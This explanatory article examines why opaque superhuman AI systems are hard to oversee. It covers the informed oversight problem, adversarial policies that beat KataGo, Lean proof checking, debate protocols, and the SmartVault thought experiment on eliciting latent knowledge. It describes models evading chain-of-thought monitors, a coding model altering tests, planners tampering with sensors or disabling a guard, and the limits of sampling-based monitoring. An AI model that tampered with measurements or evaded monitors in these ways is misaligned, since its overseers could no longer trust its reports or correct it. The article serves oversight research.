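# Opaque superhuman AI systems: why they are hard to oversee, and whether they can be avoided

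## What an opaque superhuman system is

An opaque superhuman system is an AI system that does some task better than any person can, with no intermediate steps between input and output that a person could read and understand. It turns sensor readings or a question into an action or an answer entirely through arithmetic on long lists of numbers. No developer has announced a general system of this kind, but some existing systems have some of its properties. These include programs that play board games far above the human level, networks that turn camera images into steering commands, and language models that carry out long tasks on a computer while still writing out much of their reasoning in words.

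Drexler (2015) gave an early statement of the worry in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He considered a difficult transition to advanced AI, assuming that the content and mechanisms of emerging superintelligent systems "are effectively opaque", that people would use these systems widely anyway, and that no full solution to the risks would be ready in time. These assumptions raise the questions of what makes such systems hard to oversee, whether developers should avoid building them, and whether the same capability is possible without the opacity.

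### From observations to actions

Researchers describe what such a system does by its policy, the learned function that maps what the system has observed so far to what it does next. In symbols,

$a_t = \pi(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$

where $o_1$ to $o_t$ are the observations up to time $t$, $\pi$ is the policy and $a_t$ is the action. An observation may be a camera frame, a board position or a line of text from a computer terminal. An action may be a steering angle, a move or a typed command. Because the policy takes the whole history as its input, the formula allows for memory. It leaves open how $\pi$ gets from the observations to the action.

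In current systems $\pi$ is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions in between. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and large networks have billions of them. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environment, but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not typically choose the weights' final values. To that extent they do not determine how the network solves its problem.

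A procedure called gradient descent sets the weights instead. The training program runs the network on examples and scores each output with a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes the quantity to minimise as the average loss over the training data,

$R(\hat{f}) = \mathbb{E}[L(\hat{f}(X), Y)]$

where $\hat{f}$ is the function the network computes, $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the outputs it ought to give. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, nudges the weight in the better direction, and then repeats the whole step a great many times. There is nothing mysterious in this. Students in a first course often have to write the procedure themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes in separating the training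 of a network, which is transparent, from the trained network, which is not.

Under outcome supervision, feedback depends only on the final result, such as whether the game was won or the software passed its tests, and not on how the network reached it. Training is end-to-end when a single network covers the whole path from input to output and receives feedback only on the final result. For example, a network can learn to steer from recordings of human drivers. Training corrects it whenever its steering angle differs from the driver's, but never checks whether it first located the edge of the road. The network may learn to do something like locating the edge if that helps, but it may instead learn to use another cue in the image that works as well, and the loss would be the same.

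Zednik says the developers' lack of influence is also a great advantage, because machine learning often finds subtle and unintuitive solutions that traditional methods would be unlikely to find. Superhuman performance and opacity therefore have at least partly the same cause, which is why it is hard to keep one without the other.

### Opaque to whom

Duede notes that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since its developers can see every weight and a computer can work through the calculations. But he calls its logic largely "semantically unintelligible" because, in general, nobody can say what the parts of the formula stand for in the world or how they combine to produce the output. In a simple linear regression, by contrast, each coefficient belongs to a named variable, such as income or age, and a reader can see directly how changing that variable changes the prediction.

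*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes this "prediction opacity" from "learning opacity", the opacity of the process that produced the network. An overseer cares mostly about prediction opacity, but the two are connected because what the network computes is a result of how it learned.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work on computer simulation is the starting point for much of this literature, called a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. He called a system essentially opaque if such knowledge is "impossible, given the nature of" the person (quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026). On Zednik's reading, this impossibility is practical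 and depends on time, money and computing power, so better analytic tools could reduce essential opacity.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) similarly distinguishes opacity in practice, which affects a particular user, from opacity in principle, which affects everyone, including the developers. The paper argues that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways. The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the argument given for opacity in principle doesn't establish it. That argument is that these systems have set part of their own program without a human overseeing the process, but people might still be able to learn to read the program afterwards. Experiments are needed to find out how much of a network researchers can recover.

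A narrower definition of "opaque" is more useful for oversight. In this sense, a system is opaque if people cannot read and understand any intermediate step between its input and its output. Every large language model is a black box by Wood and Rebera's standard. By the narrower one, a model that writes out its working, and needs that working to reach its answer, is partly readable, even though nobody can fully interpret the network that produces each word. The same model can be readable to the company that built it and opaque to a regulator who cannot see its reasoning text. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers may be reluctant to give outsiders the raw text, because competitors could train their own models on it.

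### Superhuman performance and autonomy

A system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than any human. It may be superhuman narrowly, at one game or one kind of calculation, or generally, across most of the intellectual work that people do. The term describes only how well a system performs, so a superhuman system isn't necessarily opaque. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division, and its designers understand it completely. A system can also be opaque without being superhuman at anything, as is the case for a small network that sorts photographs badly.

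Autonomy is also a separate property. Wood and Rebera define autonomous systems as those that can carry out core tasks normally requiring human judgment, without human input or oversight at the time. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* contrasts using a tool with handing a complex task to another person, who can make a range of decisions without being told each course of action beforehand.

Wood and Rebera use a security example to show what can happen when an opaque system is also autonomous. Suppose an opaque image-recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons its users could not have foreseen. If the system only makes recommendations, an officer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and corrects the mistake. If the same recogniser is built into a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, perhaps beyond the range of its radio link, it is no more opaque, but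 there may be nobody in a position to stop the weapon.

Duede argues that opacity can be harmless when people justify the final claim by other means. In his example, researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from its geometric properties. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, which persuaded the researchers that some connection existed. They measured which inputs the predictions depended on most, narrowed the search to three quantities and formulated a conjecture. The justification for that conjecture then had to come from mathematics, not from the workings of the network. So opacity matters most when people treat a system's output as a finding in its own right, or when the system acts on it directly.

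### Four systems compared

Board games are the clearest example of narrow superhuman skill. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, with the winner of each game as the measure of success. The program searches ahead, and a person can print out the lines of play it considered, but it gives each position a score without explaining it. It chooses its moves entirely on its own, which is almost harmless because it can only place stones.

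A network that steers a car from camera images is opaque in the same way, and its actions can have far more serious consequences. But if it learned by copying human drivers, its training did not reward it for driving better than they do.

A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser or a terminal, that works through a task in many steps. Its distinctive feature is the chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next step. Writing this text makes the model more capable and, as a by-product, gives developers a readable record of its work.

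Such agents have a wide range of skills, but how well they work on their own varies by task. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that reasoning models can now operate computers and carry out research projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents succeeded on their own at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By type of work, the estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

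The remaining system is a hypothetical general agent that outperforms people at most things, acts on its own, and does its long reasoning in internal vectors of numbers without writing it down. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "latent reasoning", and forum writers call it "neuralese".

| System | Readable steps between input and action | Superhuman | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Lines of play, but no reasons for the evaluations | Yes, at one game | Yes, within the game |
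| Camera-to-steering network | None | Not by copying human drivers | Yes, moment to moment |
| Language-model agent with written reasoning | Much of the reasoning, in words | On some tasks | Partly, and more on short tasks |
| General agent with latent reasoning (hypothetical) | None | Yes, across most tasks | Yes |

Only the hypothetical agent fully combines all three properties, and people dispute how close present systems are to it. Davies and Bearman, whose audit runs to October 2026, find that frontier models, the most capable of their time, still put their reasoning into text and that no developer has confirmed using a latent-reasoning architecture in one. But overseers can now learn less from that text. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that an overseer can tell less about what it is doing and why.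 The company based this largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it reports better alignment overall. In some tests, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitoring, according to its system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models become more intelligent, but it bases that forecast on two measures it calls imperfect proxies.

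### What an overseer can inspect

Oversight here means the ability to detect unwanted behaviour or properties. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, divides it into auditing before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor might put a model through staged situations to see whether it cheats. A monitor, often another AI model, checks what the system writes and does while it works. An investigator works back from the damage through the logs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes oversight in this sense from control, the capacity to constrain or stop an action. People can have oversight without control, like a passenger who sees that a car is heading for a wall but has no brake.

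All of this work draws on a few kinds of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists a model's internal activations (the numbers its network produces while running), its chain of thought, its external actions, and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems. An overseer can also examine the system's inputs and the results of its actions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring models' written reasoning, but acknowledges that this, like every other known method, misses some misbehaviour. White-box methods examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its outputs. Taylor reports that simple versions are coming into use in commercial products, but that more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical work. He adds that monitoring actions alone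 gives a baseline for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

An overseer of the Go program can manage without much of this, because the rules of the game determine who won. The hypothetical general agent produces no written reasoning, so until white-box methods improve, its overseer has to rely mostly on its inputs, actions and results. A person then has to recognise a harmful action even when it is part of a plan that no person could have devised.

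## Judging outputs that no human could have produced

An overseer who sees only a system's actions and results has to judge whether they are good. A driving instructor can do this with a learner because the instructor knows more about driving. A superhuman system, however, knows more than its overseer. The overseer may see an action in full and still be unable to tell whether it is good, because that depends on consequences that only the system has worked out.

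### The informed oversight problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty in 2016 and called it the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer, B, who controls the reward of another agent, A. The agent produces an action $y$ and receives a reward $B(y)$. The overseer cares about $U(y)$, how good the action really is by the overseer's own standards. Training pushes the agent towards actions with a high $B(y)$, so the overseer needs those actions to have a high $U(y)$ too.

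They will be if $B(y)$ is an "efficient" estimate of $U(y)$ relative to A. Roughly, this means that the agent cannot predict, from what it knows, when the reward will be too high or too low. In symbols,

$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$

for every action $y$ the agent could take, where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the expected value given the agent's knowledge.

Suppose an AI system defends a company's network and can choose between two repairs. One stops the attacks that show up in the logs but leaves open a hole that only the system has noticed. The other closes the hole but looks clumsy. An overseer who doesn't know about the hole might give the first repair 9 out of 10 and the second 6, when their true values are 2 and 8. Training on these scores makes the system more likely to choose the bad repair next time. This can happen even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because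 training strengthens whatever scored well. The overseer also saw the same logs as the system, so the mistake doesn't depend on false sensor readings, which are a further problem.

Arbital adds that the problem can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. If a teacher asks for an original essay and a pupil copies one from an obscure book, a clever teacher who has never seen the book may still give it full marks. An OpenAI manager made a similar mistake in October 2025, announcing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had in fact found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. The misleading announcement came from people, not from the model, but it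 illustrates the difficulty, because a correct proof reads the same whether the model devised it or looked it up.

Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and give up much of what the system could do for them. Process supervision, which rewards the steps of the work instead of its result, helps only if people can judge the steps.

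### Hard to find, easy to check

For some tasks, an overseer can check an answer without knowing how the system found it or what other information it had. Finding the prime factors of a very long number can take an impractical amount of computing, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors and check that the product matches the original number.

Other outputs are about as hard to check as to produce. An economic plan may take years to show its effects, and even then people have to guess what would have happened without it. Waiting for results is reasonable when a bad result is easy to reverse, but not when it is permanent.

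Answers within the same subject can be easy or hard to check. In competition mathematics, a grader often just compares a short answer with the known one. Research mathematics requires a complete argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, says such arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

### What a winning record leaves out

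Go has a clear test of success, since one player wins, but the quality of a single move can be very hard to judge. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that expert commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. In the fourth game AlphaGo answered a surprising move by Lee with a real mistake, and lost. The experts could see when a move was strange, but they couldn't tell from that alone whether it was brilliant or wrong. Researchers have since extracted some concepts from a related program, AlphaZero, but they had to look inside its network to find them.

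The obvious alternative is to ignore individual moves and count wins. This measures an average,

$R = \sum_s P(s)\,L(s)$

where $s$ is a type of situation, $P(s)$ is how often it comes up and $L(s)$ is the program's loss when it does, from 0 to 1. If one type of position comes up in one game in a million, a program that always loses from it will lose at most one extra game in a million. The record will look excellent. But an opponent who knows how to reach that position can bring it about in every game.

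In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such positions in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers instead trained an attacking program, which they call an adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights. The adversary first played early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

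The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

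So they trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's strength depends on its number of "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate is well above the best human level, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

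The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only a move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick by studying the games, then used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Unlike move 37, the moves that looked wrong to an ordinary player in these games were mistakes, so a superhuman program does not always have a deep reason for a move that looks wrong.

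KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's architecture caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

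| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
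| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained adversary was almost useless once the defended program searched more deeply, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. They think training on a much larger variety of attacks might produce a robust program. But every defence failed against some new adversary, usually one that used another version of the same trick. People see these as minor variations and easily defend against them, but the networks apparently did not learn the general idea.

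Go may be unusual, since a program that practises only against itself can play for a long time without encountering a certain kind of position. But in other ways Go should be an easy case, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs play far better than any person.

Testing gives an overseer only limited assurance. If a system passes 1,000 independent test cases, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases of that kind. This calculation doesn't cover other kinds of case, and the failures that matter most may occur in situations that no tester thought of or that someone creates on purpose.

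### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a checker can sometimes cover every case at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts largely written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

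In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a permitted rule. A proof that passes is valid, however strange it looks and whoever wrote it. This solves the informed oversight problem for one narrow question, whether the theorem follows from the axioms. Unless the kernel has a bug, a model cannot use its greater knowledge of mathematics to get credit for an invalid proof.

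Checking a solution can also take less time than finding it. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model spent about 88 hours developing the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

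People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. If someone mistakenly writes a condition that no number satisfies, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about "all numbers that satisfy the condition". Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) also points out that formalising a result does not show whether it is new or important.

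By its count, only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a formalisation. OpenAI had set a higher standard in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Lean lets users mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and return to it later, but Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs in that release contained no such gaps.

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of the October manuscripts without Lean proofs within about a day. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The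 mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". When the article's writer asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof may not be able to judge that criticism either.

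Machine-checked proof has a narrower use outside mathematics. Engineers can specify and prove some properties of software, but nobody has a formal definition of a sound business plan or a harmless action. To evaluate these, an overseer still depends on human judgment, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

### Using one AI system to check another

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to make that help trustworthy. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges the argument, and the judgment provides the reward for both systems. The hope is that the debaters will narrow a large disagreement down to a point that the person can settle.

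*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate between AI systems with the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code and a second, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, the first system traces through the function to defend it, and the critic objects to one step that relies on an outside library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

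However, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to resolve. The opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it, and so lose to a false argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it occurred in earlier experiments. A solution from 2024 requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form people can judge. For the code example, that would mean documenting how and why every piece works, which gives up much of the efficiency of debate.

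The prover-estimator protocol, which first appeared in 2025, instead gives the two systems different jobs. The prover is called Alice and the estimator Bob.

1. Alice proposes an answer and breaks her argument for it into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to judge.

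In the older protocol, the critic had to find the flaw. Here Bob can give low probabilities to a suspicious set of subclaims, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. She can't do this reliably if she has hidden a mistake so well that she can't find it herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can break the problem into solvable subproblems in a stable way. The second, soundness, is that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computational effort comparable to hers. The soundness proof shows that Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. The construction repeatedly plays Alice's strategy against itself, so she must commit to it before Bob chooses his.

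The results mainly concern yes-or-no questions in the class

$\Gamma^{\mathcal{O}}(T) = \mathsf{NTIME}^{\mathcal{O}}(T) \cap \mathsf{coNTIME}^{\mathcal{O}}(T)$

where $\mathcal{O}$ stands for human judgment on small questions. $\mathsf{NTIME}^{\mathcal{O}}(T)$ contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that someone could check within time $T$ by consulting that judgment, and $\mathsf{coNTIME}^{\mathcal{O}}(T)$ does the same for "no". A question in $\Gamma^{\mathcal{O}}(T)$ therefore has a checkable proof whichever answer is right. The full proof may be far too long for a person to read, and the debate is meant to make reading it unnecessary.

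Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims should not have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be true. If Bob gives each step a reasonable-looking probability of 99 per cent, the probability that all are true is only about 37 per cent, so Alice could lose even though her argument is correct. If the conclusion needs only 80 of the steps to be true, Bob can lower each probability to 95 per cent and the conclusion remains almost certain. In the software example, Alice could meet the requirement with many overlapping tests, so that the case for her code does not depend on any one of them.

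When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects correct answers along with false ones. This is cautious, but it could rule out a lot of useful work, including long proofs in which every step is essential. Stability was also easy to define incorrectly. An earlier version of the paper defined it with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected version uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

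The theorems also assume that people answer the small questions correctly. They describe what happens when both systems play well, so developers would still have to show that training produces such play. Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have had some encouraging results on standard datasets. In the essay *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano raises the harder question of whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand", even with a large team and plenty of time. If there are, a debate that relies on such reasoning might never reach a point that a person can settle.

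### More output than people can read

Even when people can judge each output, they may not have time to. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification in Lean. Another mathematician said that just reading the summaries, in a document of about 40 pages, was overwhelming.

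Mathematicians can leave a manuscript unread for a year without harm, but an AI agent that edits files or sends messages may have finished before anyone looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Many agents ask for permission before they act, but users stop paying attention when they see the same request repeatedly, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, and may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

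When an AI agent takes too many actions for people to check them all, they can review a random sample. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person can examine 20 of them properly. If 100 of the actions are harmful, the reviewer has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one, but if only one is harmful, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring harmful behaviour but a poor way to prevent a single irreversible act. An AI monitor can choose which actions a person should see, but the person then depends on the monitor to identify the important ones.

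Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people become worse at oversight the longer they rely on automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to step in when the situation is most difficult. Mitchell and colleagues take much of their evidence from older kinds of automation, and they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging.

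They also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly use human feedback to train their models, and if that feedback includes approvals that tired users gave without looking, training will reward actions that nobody judged.

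## When the sensors can be deceived

Overseers usually learn about results through instruments, such as a camera, a bank statement or a set of software tests. An AI system whose reward depends on the readings can improve them by doing its task well or by interfering with the instruments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls such interference measurement tampering. One of its examples is a coding model that changes a program's tests instead of making the program pass them.

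A programmer who opens the test file will probably notice the tampering. But when nobody can follow what a system did, the overseer may have no evidence except the sensor readings. This differs from the informed oversight problem because the evidence is false, whereas in informed oversight people misjudge accurate evidence.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a thought experiment. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and anti-theft machinery. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The arrangement has five parts.

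1. The sensors record what happens. In the simplest version, there is one camera pointing at the diamond.
2. The predictor, a neural network, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
3. The planner searches through many sequences of actions for the one with the best predicted footage.
4. The human judge decides how good the predicted footage looks. A model trained on such judgments can stand in for the person, since the planner considers far more plans than anyone could watch.
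5. The reporter, an extra component attached to the predictor, answers the judge's questions, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Without the reporter, the planner chooses

$a^* = \arg\max_a J(P(o, a))$

where $o$ is the footage so far, $a$ is a sequence of actions, $P(o,a)$ is the predicted footage and $J$ is the judge's score. Nothing in this formula refers to the diamond itself. A plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens can score as well as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

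A plan that tampers with the sensors may even score better than an honest one. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, and ten of them cover the camera lens with a photograph. Even the best honest plan leaves some chance that a robber gets in, so the judge gives it 9 out of 10. The photograph always looks perfect, so the tampering plans get 10. The planner will then choose one of those ten, although they make up only 0.001 per cent of the options.

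Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, perhaps pointed at each other, or to send a guard to look, but they don't want to rely on these measures. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that deceives every sensor at once, and in the worst case it would incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself.

Extra data also helps only if people can interpret it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The operator can receive the same lidar data as the drone and still not know what shapes are in front of it.

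The reporter is a more ambitious solution. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow take the photograph into account. It therefore has information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report such information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They limit it to questions with a plain answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If the answer is no, the judge can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

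### Two ways to answer the same questions

The simplest way to train a reporter is on situations that people fully understand. For example, a weak AI system could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be crude and obvious. People label each episode, and the developers train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will still answer correctly when a much stronger system makes the plans.

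However, at least two reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. For instance, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while people think of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator would find the diamond among those points and name the place.

The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to calculate what a person who saw them would conclude. It ignores what else the predictor has worked out about the room. If a photograph covers the lens and would fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. An owner who relied on it would still have the original problem of a planner that gains by fooling people.

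A toy example with invented numbers shows how training selects between them. Suppose people labelled 10,000 episodes, and in 40 of these somebody stole the diamond and tampered with the camera, but the labellers missed it and wrote "safe". Assume that the predictor detected all 40 thefts and that the human simulator models the labellers perfectly.

| Training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
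|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 episodes | 40 answers marked wrong | None marked wrong |
| The 40 episodes removed | None marked wrong | None marked wrong |
| The 40 episodes relabelled correctly | None marked wrong | 40 answers marked wrong |

With the original labels, the honest reporter has an error rate of 0.4 per cent and the dishonest one has none, so training favours the dishonest one. Removing the 40 episodes that fooled the labellers leaves 9,960 on which the two reporters give identical answers, so both have the same loss and the data favours neither. Correct labels for the 40 episodes would favour the honest reporter, but somebody would have to find out what happened in those episodes to write them.

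Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of the first two rows. They call an answer honest if it is the value the system itself considers most probable,

$y_{\text{honest}} = \arg\max_y \Pr_A(Y = y \mid x_A)$

where $Y$ is the hidden fact, $x_A$ is what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ is probability according to its own beliefs. What they call an evaluation simulator instead gives

$y_{\text{sim}} = \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid x_E)$

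where $x_E$ is what the evaluator observes. The evaluator may be a person or some other checking mechanism. In this formula, the evaluator has a correct general picture of the world and lacks only information, which the researchers acknowledge is too optimistic.

They then consider "robustly capable" systems, which do as well as possible at their training objective even when conditions change. For example, if a weather system's wind gauge jams at zero, the system should start to estimate the wind from its other readings, as long as its reward depends on the actual weather. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. A system can learn to copy a labeller's consistent failure to notice photographs over the lens, but it can't learn to copy a labeller's random button-pressing mistakes.

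If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce the simulator. This theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, and it applies only to training methods that treat equally capable systems the same. It may not apply to a method that favors one kind of internal computation over another. The proof also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables.

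### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for such a method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that training would produce the wrong reporter. The researchers want a method that works in the worst case because they fear that one designed for human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to replace it.

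Under one proposal, someone who knows what happened writes the labels. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool observers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, because the label comes from the operator.

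The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has detected the trick. But a superhuman planner might later corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. Even the most thorough human observer would miss that, so the reporter would not report it.

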